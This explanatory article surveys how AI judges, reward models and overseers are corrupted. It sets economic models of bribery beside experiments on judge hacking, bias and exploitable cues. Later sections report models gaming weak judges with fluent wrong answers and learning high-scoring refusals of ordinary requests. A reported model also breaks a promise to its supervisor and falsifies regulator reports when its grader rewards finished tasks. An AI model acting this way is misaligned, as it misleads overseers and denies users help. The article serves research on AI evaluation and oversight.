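# Institutional safeguards against the corruption of AI judges and graders

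## What is an AI judge, and what would count as corrupting one?

An AI judge is an artificial intelligence model that scores another AI system's work or gives a verdict on it. Most are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use them to rank competing models on benchmarks, to produce the scores that new models learn from, and to review what AI systems do when they act on their own. Their main attraction is their low price. In October 2026, a thousand comparisons of two answers cost between $0.31 and $7.28 with the current language models tested as judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026).

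The maker of the evaluated system (the model whose work the judge scores) usually has something to gain from a good verdict, and the system itself may have learnt to produce whatever earns one. Courts have dealt with interested parties for centuries by appointing judges independently, disqualifying those with a stake in the case, seating several together and allowing appeals. Each safeguard depends on conditions that may not hold for a language model, so it helps to know first how AI judges work and what corrupting one would mean.

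### How a language model judges

A language model becomes a judge when its prompt, the text it receives, contains work to assess and a description of what to look for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates a single answer, say from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In reference-guided scoring, the prompt also includes a reference answer, which helps with factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

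A rubric divides the judge's task into a list of criteria, each of which the judge marks as a pass or a fail. In *RubricArmor* (2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics, the score is the fraction of criteria that the answer meets: s = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m, where m is the number of criteria and each v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An answer that meets six criteria out of eight scores 0.75.

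A reward model is an AI judge whose scores are used to train the system it evaluates. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes the classic kind, which learns to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of pairs of answers. It is typically a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. Developers now also use ordinary language models as reward models, with a question or a rubric in the prompt. Either way, the evaluated system is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

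Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small language model on school arithmetic problems, with a larger model as the judge. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task was to find the total. The small model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

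The judge received the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution's final answer was correct. A language model assigns a numerical weight to every word it might produce next. Wang took the difference between the weights for "Yes" and "No" and rescaled it to a score between 0 and 1. The wrong total of 31 received a score of 0.82, high enough to count as acceptance.

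The training procedure then used the score to update the small model. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the procedure subtracted the group's average score from each score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread. With an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.10 (both invented figures), the faulty solution would get (0.82 − 0.65) / 0.10 = 1.7. A positive result slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make similar solutions more likely, and a negative result makes them less likely. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the answer deserved its score. Scoring errors like this one can add up to judge hacking, a rise in the judge's scores during training without a matching rise in real quality. In these runs, the share of the model's answers to new problems that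 the judge accepted rose from 66% to 78%, while the share that were correct stayed at 61%.

Training on rubric scores works the same way and can be done cheaply. In a demonstration from *Autorubric* (2026), the judging for fifty training steps cost roughly $12 in total, with about seven criteria per rubric. The mean score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then slipped back.

An AI overseer judges agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running programs. It reviews the steps as well as the finished product. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes a judging stage inside the agent's working loop that could, in principle, catch failures as they happen, and mentions an agent that accidentally deleted a company's database. If an overseer is too lenient, the result can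 be a deletion like this one rather than just a misleading table of benchmark results.

### Corruption, error and disagreement

The usual definitions of corruption fit machines badly, and they don't cover every human case either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* opens with a familiar definition, the abuse of power by a public official for private gain, and then gives counterexamples. A boxer who takes money to lose a fight holds no public office, and police officers who fabricate evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice gain nothing privately. The entry then sets out the philosopher Seumas Miller's causal theory, on which an act is corrupt because it has the effect of undermining an institution's processes or purposes, or of spoiling the character of someone who holds a role there.

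An AI judge is supposed to assess work on its merits. Corruption is influence that shifts verdicts in favour of an interested party for reasons other than those merits. Without that influence, the same work would have fared worse, either before the same judge or before the judge that a disinterested person would have chosen.

Miller's theory also requires that someone involved foresaw the damage, should have foreseen it, or could have avoided it, and it assumes that only human beings have minds and moral agency. The encyclopedia's example is a court system whose funding shrinks over decades until its magistrates judge worse, without anyone being able to notice or stop it. This is arguably corrosion rather than corruption. By this standard, a language model could never be guilty of taking a bribe, though a person who exploited it could be guilty. A definition based on verdicts leaves guilt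 aside because an experimenter can measure whether a verdict changed but not whether a model is to blame.

Much of the error in judging is random, meaning that identical material gets different verdicts. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at "temperature 0", the setting meant to remove chance from a model's output. Lukassen and colleagues sent the same comparisons twice to five language models from 2026, which repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on questions ranging from code to role play. They subtracted this random variation to isolate the effect of an irrelevant cue. If a judge keeps 97% of its verdicts when it gets the same prompt twice, but only 80% after a fake citation is added, the citation accounts for 17 percentage points.

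A judge can also err in a consistent direction without favouring anybody. Feuer and colleagues define bias as a systematic deviation from the ideal judgment that comes from factors outside the rubric. The standard example is position bias, where the verdict depends on which answer comes first. If a coin toss decides the order, this bias hurts both sides equally. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for the language models from 2026, so the problem has nearly gone in pairwise judging. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) also found position bias in rubric scoring, in judges that preferred score options at particular places in the list.

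Some errors follow no notable pattern. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that reviewed a contract and correctly flagged the clause tying the client in for three years. The judge failed the agent for overlooking a typo, and nobody stood to gain from that verdict.

Honest disagreement is different again, because there may be no error at all. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled according to whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All 100 agreed on some pairs but split almost evenly among the three labels on others. A judge that takes a minority side in such a split has not obviously gone wrong. Researchers at the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab found that users' own criteria also changed as they saw more of a model's output. A verdict that differs from last month's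 is therefore weak evidence of corruption, unless the changes keep favouring the same party.

### Four routes to a bent verdict

Inducement influences a judge through the judge's own interests. UNODC's *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct* (2018), an international code for judges, requires decisions free of "inducements, pressures, threats or interference". A litigant may pay for a favourable ruling or threaten harm if the ruling is unfavourable. The equivalent for an AI judge is a message that ties a benefit or penalty for the judge itself to its verdict.

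Kinship and sympathy can corrupt a judge without any exchange. The Bangalore Principles have a separate rule for family and social ties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes nepotism from bribery because the favoured relative need not give anything back. For an AI judge, kinship means sharing an origin with the system it evaluates, and sympathy means responding to what will happen to that system.

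In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges show something like sympathy for the model they evaluate. Three judges labelled the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. In some runs, the prompt included one extra sentence about what the scores would mean for the evaluated model: retraining, permanent shutdown, or release to millions of users. The extra sentence mostly made verdicts more lenient. In the largest shift, one judge's detection of subtly harmful answers fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when high scores would lead to the model's release. Sympathy does not easily explain this, because the same judge's rate on the same answers fell by only 2.3 points when shutdown was at stake. The cause of the leniency is unclear, but it still meets the definition of corruption because the answers had not changed and the evaluated model benefited.

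Manipulation through the submitted work requires only that the judge read the submission. A witness who lies corrupts a trial, though the judge who believes the lie may be honest. Features of a text that have no bearing on its quality can greatly change an AI judge's verdict. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which are inexpensive judges that return probabilities instead of text. When the better of two answers had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Manipulation also doesn't require a plan. The wrong total of 31 was an ordinary error when the judge first accepted it, but once training rewards such answers and the model produces more of them, the errors consistently favour the evaluated system.

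Capture can also target whoever appoints, pays or configures the judge. *Judicial corruption fuels impunity, corrodes rule of law* (2007), a press release from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, says that the Peruvian president Alberto Fujimori had sensitive cases transferred to more pliable judges. It also lists manipulating appointments and salaries among the subtler forms of political interference. A judge in such a system may never receive an improper request. Similarly, whoever runs an AI judge chooses the model, writes the prompt and the rubric, and decides which results to publish. An interested party who controls any of these doesn't need to corrupt the judge directly.

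### Three hard cases

An AI judge that favours long answers is biased, and the bias becomes a means of corruption once a party pads its answers to score higher. Three of the four models in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) showed a length bias, which by itself benefits whoever happens to write at length. Training can also produce padding without anyone intending it. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model that learnt directly from an AI judge's scores raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another AI judge compares answers, from 30.0% to 42.2%. The gain disappeared after a correction for length, with the rate going from 28.2% to 26.9%. Whether padding helps depends on the judge. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it, while all five language models from 2026 penalised it. In the *Autorubric* run, the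 answers became a third shorter.

A judge that favours its own model's style is harder to classify. It may apply the same taste to everyone's work, and its own model may happen to share that taste. But the advantage always goes to the same developer, which has an interest in the result. If the preference is greater than the quality of the work explains, it is corruption by kinship, whether or not the judge can recognise its own model's work. Showing this requires a comparison with other judges, since the work may deserve its high scores. Self-preference therefore means that a judge ranks its own model's work higher than other judges rank the same work, and some checks do not find it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave descriptions by its own model an average of 0.48, while a judge from Google's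 Gemini family gave them 0.58. On a second measure, each judge scored its own model slightly higher, but this did not affect the ranking.

If a laboratory tries several judges on its product and publishes the most favorable result, that is capture, even though every judge scored the product as it would have scored anyone's. The published score is higher than a disinterested choice of judge would have produced. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, found that changing the judge often reorders the models, and a preregistered study from November 2026 is titled *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. The descriptions that GPT-5.4 and Gemini scored are a small example. GPT-5.4 ranked Gemini's first, by 0.60 to 0.59 over those of Anthropic's Claude, while the Gemini judge ranked Claude's first, by 0.68 to 0.67. Google and Anthropic could each have claimed the lead by choosing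 the judge that favored its model. A laboratory does nothing wrong if it picks a judge for its accuracy before seeing how its own product fares, but outsiders who see only the final score cannot tell it from a laboratory that picked the judge for the result.

### A judge with no bank account

An AI judge can be corrupted even though a language model has no bank account, relatives or career to protect. *An Anatomy of Corruption* calls greed "but one species in the genus of corrupting motives", and the favoured party does not need the judge to have a motive at all. A bribe is useful because it lets the briber know before the hearing which way the ruling will go, and any other dependable way of moving the verdict is just as useful. A known bias, unlike random error, gives this advantage to anyone who can trigger it. For example, a contestant who controlled the order of the answers could have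 exploited the bias of the judges of 2024.

An AI judge is in one respect easier to corrupt than a human judge. Each attempt to bribe a human risks exposure, whereas someone with access to an AI judge, or to a model much like it, can try thousands of versions of the same work for a few dollars and keep the one that scores best. Influence can also matter without reversing a verdict. Several of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tried on typed decision models moved the probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts without changing the verdict. In reinforcement learning, a change of that size in the score can determine which of eight answers the model learns to repeat.

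## What makes human judges hard to bribe?

Human judges who take bribes risk losing their salary, career and reputation. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, modelled how police officers, auditors and other enforcers weigh a bribe against the risk of being caught. Economists who study corruption still start from their model.

### The price of a verdict

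Suppose that someone offers a judge a bribe b. With probability p the authorities catch the judge, who then loses the bribe and a further amount L. With probability 1 − p nobody finds out and the judge keeps b. The bribe is worth taking if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss, (1 − p)b > pL, which rearranges to

b > pL / (1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and L = 100, the bribe must exceed 20 / 0.8 = 25. In *Corruption Lecture* (2017), the economist Olken takes L to be the official's wage minus what they could earn elsewhere after dismissal. Fines, prison and disgrace would increase L.

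Doubling L to 200 raises the minimum bribe from 25 to 50, while doubling p to 0.4 raises it to 67. If p is zero, the minimum is zero too, however severe the penalty. Good pay can make up for weak detection, but it gets expensive. To make a bribe of 25 unattractive, a judge needs to earn 100 more than elsewhere if p is 0.2, and 475 more if p is 0.05. Becker and Stigler suggested recovering this premium by selling the job at the start, so that the state could pay well and audit rarely. But Olken points out that high entry fees would tempt the state to dismiss people without cause.

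The model also accounts for conscience. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, subtract from the bribe a "dishonesty cost" that differs from person to person. A judge who would otherwise accept a bribe of 25, but would pay 40 to avoid feeling dishonest, will accept no less than 65. The model implies that a corrupt court may attract people with little conscience, because they gain the most from working there, but there is little evidence on this.

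Better evidence that detection matters comes from officials other than judges. In an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what they had actually cost. The audits cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, or 30%, but about 19% of the money still went missing. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but mostly faulty paperwork that would not support a prosecution. The p in the formula is therefore the chance of punishment, which can stay low even when an inspection is certain. Village officials and project heads also got more of their relatives hired on the audited projects, so some of the corruption had moved into hiring, which the auditors were not checking.

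The evidence on pay is more mixed. Olken and Pande describe a crackdown in Buenos Aires hospitals, during which prices for basic supplies fell by 15% and later settled at 10% below the old level. Higher pay for purchasing officers was associated with lower prices only in the later phase, when auditing had eased. This fits the formula, since a good salary adds little when near-certain detection already deters everyone. Officials do seem to consider what they could lose in the future, including bribes. In an Indian employment programme, theft on one type of project fell by 80% after fraud on another type became more lucrative, presumably because officials had more to lose if they were caught.

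Bribes to judges are rarely recorded, but in Peru, President Fujimori's secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept receipts and filmed himself paying people. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) found that judges on the higher courts mostly received $5,000 to $10,000 a month, two or three times their official salaries, though the data on judges are incomplete. The owner of a television channel typically cost about a hundred times as much. McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. A free press can expose any corrupt official, so bribing the press also lowers p for everyone else who takes bribes.

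### When the judge and the judged can share the gains

The formula gives the lowest bribe a judge would accept. Whether anyone will pay that much depends on what the verdict is worth to the party under judgment. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it and a supervisor who reports on it. In his example, a worker makes pieces, some faulty, and an engineer examines a sample. The principal can see only that the pieces have arrived, and the engineer can understate the number of faults.

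If the principal can observe every payment, a fixed salary for the engineer solves the problem. The engineer gains nothing by lying, so the principal can tie the worker's pay to the report. This solution fails if the worker can pay the engineer secretly. If a clean report earns the worker a bonus of 40 (an invented figure), the worker can offer the engineer part of it, and both then gain from a clean report regardless of the quality of the pieces. In Tirole's simplest case, the reports become worthless and the principal is better off not hiring an engineer.

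Tirole's example leaves out the risk of being caught. When that risk is included, a deal is possible only if the verdict is worth more to the party than the judge's minimum price. If that minimum is 25, a party could profit from bribing the judge to win a bonus of 40, but not a bonus of 20. A judge who is safe enough for small decisions may therefore be unsafe for large ones. Tirole similarly concludes that the possibility of collusion limits how strongly organisations can reward people based on a supervisor's word. They can offer stronger rewards if they can later observe a result that reflects the true quality of the work, because they can then tie the supervisor's pay to it.

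Tirole argues that most hidden transfers are not monetary. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with the employees they supervised. Long relationships make such arrangements easier to sustain, which Tirole thinks helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and governments rotate civil servants.

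### What each safeguard changes

If a judge's minimum price is 25 and the verdict is worth 40 to a party, any bribe between 25 and 40 benefits both of them unless there are further safeguards.

Recusal, the removal of a judge with a conflict of interest, takes away a motive that exists before anyone offers a bribe. If the judge owns shares that would gain 30 from the verdict, and would lose that gain if caught, the temptation is already above 25 and the party does not have to pay anything.

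Random assignment makes bribery harder because a party that has to pay before the draw doesn't know which judge to bribe. Suppose ten judges might get the case, each bribe costs 25, and a favorable verdict is worth 40. Bribing all ten would cost 250, while bribing one would buy only a one-in-ten chance of the verdict. The protection ends when the court announces the judge's name, unless too little time remains to arrange a bribe.

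With a panel, the party has to bribe a majority. Two judges out of three cost 50, and three out of five cost 75, although theories of vote buying in committees describe cleverer offers that cost less. The possibility of an appeal makes a bribe less worthwhile because the verdict may not stand. If the opponent has an even chance of getting it overturned, its value to the briber falls from 40 to 20, which is less than the judge's price of 25. Theories of appeal also describe other purposes, such as correcting honest mistakes.

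Written reasons and audits raise p. A judge who has to explain a ruling must find grounds that other lawyers will accept, and auditors check those grounds. If the two safeguards raise p from 0.2 to 0.4, the minimum price rises to 67, and bribing two of three judges would cost at least 133.

All of this assumes that the party does not control L. If a company can dismiss its own judge for an unfavourable verdict, the judge risks that loss for being honest rather than for being corrupt, so independent appointment matters even where nobody offers a bribe.

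### Bias without a bargain

A judge can also favour one side without weighing any offer. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that this is much more common among professionals than deliberate corruption. It examines American accounting firms, which check companies' accounts on behalf of investors but are paid by the companies. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it and look harder for flaws in the evidence against it, usually without realising it.

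The authors describe how this could escalate over four years. An auditor first lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are both covering up what they have done. Nobody offered a bribe, and no single decision was large enough to prompt the auditor to make the calculation in the formula.

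Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether imagining a different employer changed the judgments of 139 auditors from large accounting firms. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference is modest, but the auditors had strong reasons to be careful. They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

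In another experiment, members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company, then privately estimated its value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was close to that of a panel of experts. Their roles still biased their private estimates, which suggests that they believed what they had said as agents. A reward larger than $3 might have worked better, but rewards and penalties can only correct a bias that people can notice in themselves.

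Deterrence is also weak because displeasing a client costs an auditor money immediately, while a lawsuit is uncertain and years away. An auditor whose bias was unintentional is also unlikely to leave evidence of intent. In hearings in 2000, the American securities regulator looked for a memo or an email that would prove deliberate bias, and the industry's lobbyists replied that no audit had been shown to be tainted.

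Moore and colleagues (2006) therefore propose changing the auditor's situation. Auditors would sell no other services to their clients, serve a fixed term during which the client cannot fire them, and take no jobs with the companies they audit. A committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, would choose the auditor, and auditors would form their own assessment before seeing the client's. The 2010 experiment gives this last idea little support, because it made no difference whether auditors first stated the right treatment or first judged the company's version. Research on compulsory rotation of audit firms is mixed. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat later tested similar reforms together.

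### Four conditions to test in AI judges

These safeguards rely on four conditions that people meet imperfectly and that AI judges may not meet at all. Experiments can test each condition.

These safeguards depend on judges erring independently. The price of 50 for two votes out of three assumes that winning over one judge does not help with the next. If the same trick works on all of them, a panel is no harder to corrupt than a single judge, choosing the judge at random gives no protection, and an appeal is likely to confirm the error. Human institutions can also fail this way. Olken considers officials whose chance of being caught falls as more of their colleagues become corrupt. If p equals the honest share and L is 100, the minimum bribe is 400 when a fifth of the officials are corrupt, but only 25 when four fifths are. Researchers can test AI judges for independence by giving several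 of them the same work, for which the correct verdicts are known, and counting how often they make the same mistakes.

Sanctions deter only judges who care about them, and it is unclear whether a language model does. Researchers can tell an AI judge that someone will review its verdicts, or that mistakes will lead to its replacement, and measure whether it becomes more accurate or harder to influence. If these warnings have no effect, audits can still correct its verdicts, and penalties can deter the company that runs it, whose managers have money and reputations to lose.

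Many safeguards start working only when someone harmed by a verdict complains. In court, the losing side knows that it has lost and usually has a reason to appeal. In Olken's Indonesian experiment, public scrutiny worked less well when the harm was spread more widely. Inviting more villagers to public meetings reduced the theft of wages, which hurt particular workers, but not the theft of building materials, which left everyone with a slightly worse road. Villagers were also poor at noticing missing materials, which accounted for most of the theft. When a reward model accepts a wrong answer, it harms people who later use the trained system and never see the verdict. Whether complaints can protect against a corrupt AI judge therefore depends on who sees its verdicts, whether they can recognise a wrong one, and whether they have anything to gain by reporting it.

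Finally, the reasons a judge gives have to reflect the real grounds for the verdict. The auditors in the experiments may have been sincere and still have left out the most important influence, which was who had hired them. Written reasons are still useful because a reader can check whether they support the conclusion, but the reader can't detect a bias from them when there are respectable arguments on both sides. Researchers can test an AI judge by changing one detail that should not matter, such as the name of the company that made the evaluated system, and running the same case again. If the verdict changes and the explanation never mentions that detail, the stated reasons were not the full grounds.

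## How have AI judges been corrupted in experiments?

Researchers have shifted the verdicts of AI judges in two main ways. Some trained a model on a judge's scores, so that it could learn what the judge would accept, and checked whether the scores kept rising after the work had stopped improving. Others kept the work fixed and told the judge in advance how its verdict would affect the system that had produced the work.

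### Training against a judge that lacks the answers

The sum about Randy's pictures comes from one of 12 pairings of a model and a judge in Wang's experiments. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The eight judges were Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and all but one were at least as large as the model they scored. The judges didn't change during training, so any rise in the scores they gave had to come from the model's answers. Every five or ten steps, Wang tested the model on the same 200 new problems and compared its answers with the correct ones.

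The judges came to accept more of these answers in all 11 pairings with acceptance data. No pairing's average accuracy rose by as much as 4 percentage points, which is roughly what chance could produce, and in several it fell sharply. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which solved 33% of the problems before training. The second column gives the probability that the judge initially scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where random scoring would give 50%.

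| Judge | Correct answer scored above wrong one | Answers accepted, before and after 150 steps | Answers correct after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 9% |

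To measure how deeply each judge had gone wrong, Wang looked at false acceptance during training. Each judge had a pass mark, fixed at the start so that 80% of correct answers passed. At that mark, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge also passed 26.5% of the smaller model's wrong answers. Between steps 101 and 150 it passed 86% of them. If f₀ is the first rate and f the second, the depth of hacking is the rise as a share of the greatest rise possible:

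h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀) = (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) ≈ 0.81.

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the same calculation gives about 0.37. Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones generally had a lower h. The rank correlation across the 12 pairings was −0.69, with a wide 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Size predicted h less reliably, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from different families ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. It therefore seems wiser to test a judge on the model's own answers before using it for training than to rely on its size.

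Some researchers expect judge hacking to depend on how far the judge is ahead of the model. Wang compared the 0.5-billion-parameter model under a judge six times its size with the 1.5-billion-parameter model under a judge five times its size. If the lead were decisive, the first pairing should have taken at least as many steps to reach an h of 0.3, but it took less than half as many. Still, 12 pairings are too few to rule the idea out, and the only judge smaller than its model was about as good at the arithmetic. The results therefore don't show what happens when a weak judge scores a much stronger model, the case that worries people who hope to use AI to oversee more capable systems.

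Accuracy could also have stayed flat because the models had little left to learn from such short training. As a control, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger model improved by 5.4 points on 500 new problems, so the judges' scores had probably prevented a real gain. The smaller model improved by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. Its collapse under the weakest judge can be, because it still solved 32% of the problems after 150 steps when it was trained with the correct answers.

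The smaller model's accuracy on its training problems rose from about 22% to as much as 47%, so a developer watching these runs could easily have thought they were going well. Checks on four pairings showed that most of the early rise came from the model giving its usual answer more consistently. It solved hardly any problems that its usual answer had got wrong before.

The wrong answers that passed were mostly fluent solutions containing a mistake. Those that passed the smallest judge were about as long as the other answers, and Wang found none of the strange character strings that sometimes confuse language models. That judge also accepted 97% of the wrong answers that had been cut off before the end.

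*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes the same pattern in a judge that sees the question, the answer and the working, but no reference answer. According to Wang, that experiment limited the model's reasoning, which may have left it with fewer legitimate ways to improve. The paper also includes a stress test without further training, in which the experimenter collects several answers to a problem and picks one that the judge accepts. If a judge accepts 26.5% of wrong answers, and its mistakes on different answers are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten wrong answers is 1 − 0.735¹⁰, or about 95%.

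Giving the judge the correct answer prevents much of the manipulation. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, 2025) found that judges which compare an answer with a reference generally resist low-effort manipulation of the text. However, training a model against a judge for hundreds of steps tests the judge harder than that, and for many tasks no reference answer is available.

### When the judge's mistakes do and don't spread

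Training a model with a judge that lacks reference answers does not always lead to judge hacking. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used such a judge to train Qwen3-1.7B, a model slightly larger than Wang's, and raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, by 4.65 points. Training on the answer key did no better. The gap between the judge's scores and the truth stayed stable throughout training. This judge was designed to give calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers scored at 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time, whereas many judges are overconfident.

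The paper notes that Qwen models can improve in reinforcement learning even when the rewards are random, so a gain on a Qwen model is weaker evidence of a good judge than it looks. On 1,758 training problems that the model mostly failed at first, the judge still helped, but less than the answer key did. A developer without an answer key most needs a dependable judge on such problems.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which of a judge's mistakes a trained model picks up. They ran reinforcement learning 814 times on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which had to answer factual questions from memory or decline to answer. When a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question only, but if the judge was consistently wrong about a kind of question, the model made the same error on new questions of that kind.

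Yue and Vance raised the rate at which a model refused questions about capitals from 5% to 90% by changing twelve verdicts by hand. The effect appeared even with a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, so an auditor who checked only the acceptance rate would have found nothing wrong. Someone who wants to change a model's behavior on one subject therefore needs to control only a small number of the judge's verdicts, as long as they all favor the same behavior.

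### Judges that reason before they score

One natural remedy is to have the judge reason in writing before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that do this with judges that score straight away. It used a broad mixture of user requests, most of which have no single correct answer. The researchers used scores from 0 to 9 given by a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for ground truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate those scores, then used them as reward models to train three other models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Finally, gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

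The judges that scored without reasoning first produced ordinary judge hacking. The scores they gave rose while those from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. A reasoning judge with only 4 billion parameters seemed to do far better, because gpt-oss-120b gave very high scores to the model trained with it. The usual test of a judge, how often it agrees with a trusted one on a fixed set of answers, would not have predicted such a difference, because the two kinds of judge were fairly close on that test after fine-tuning.

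When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, had learnt to refuse requests and to justify the refusals in a way that earned high scores from the judges. Liu and colleagues had seen similar high-scoring nonsense in earlier trials and had added a rule against it to the judge's instructions, but the model still scored well. The answers also did well on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. They beat the answers of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and placed the small Llama model above Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

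A common way to detect judge hacking is to use a held-out judge, one that did not supply the scores used in training. Here, two such judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, missed it. Both were connected to the small reasoning judge that did supply the scores. That judge had learnt from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. An unrelated judge might have noticed the trick, as the human readers did.

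The study's other comparisons are hard to interpret for the same reason. Judges that reasoned for longer produced models that received higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, and giving a detailed rubric to the judges that scored immediately did not close the gap. But gpt-oss-120b was itself vulnerable to the deception, so some of the improvement may have come from better writing and some from more effective manipulation.

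### Does the model aim at the verdict?

A model can exploit a judge without having any representation of it, by picking up a habit that the judge happens to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looks instead at reward-seeking. It defines this as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, whether that grader is an AI judge or an ordinary automatic test.

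Reward-seeking is difficult to observe because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developer behave identically as long as both want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of a model and gave them opposite beliefs. They trained the first on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts, in which the grader rewards one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The second copy read documents with the two preferences swapped. Then both copies wrote code. The measure is the difference

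gap = r(grader wants the style, leadership opposes it) − r(leadership wants it, grader opposes it),

where r is how often the model uses the style. If the first copy used it 70% of the time and the second 30% (invented figures), the model would favour the grader by 40 points. The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might have recognised the statement as a test and behaved accordingly.

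Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preference for one over the other changed comparatively little, so they had not just become more obedient in general.

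*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had said that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they had said that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model came under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

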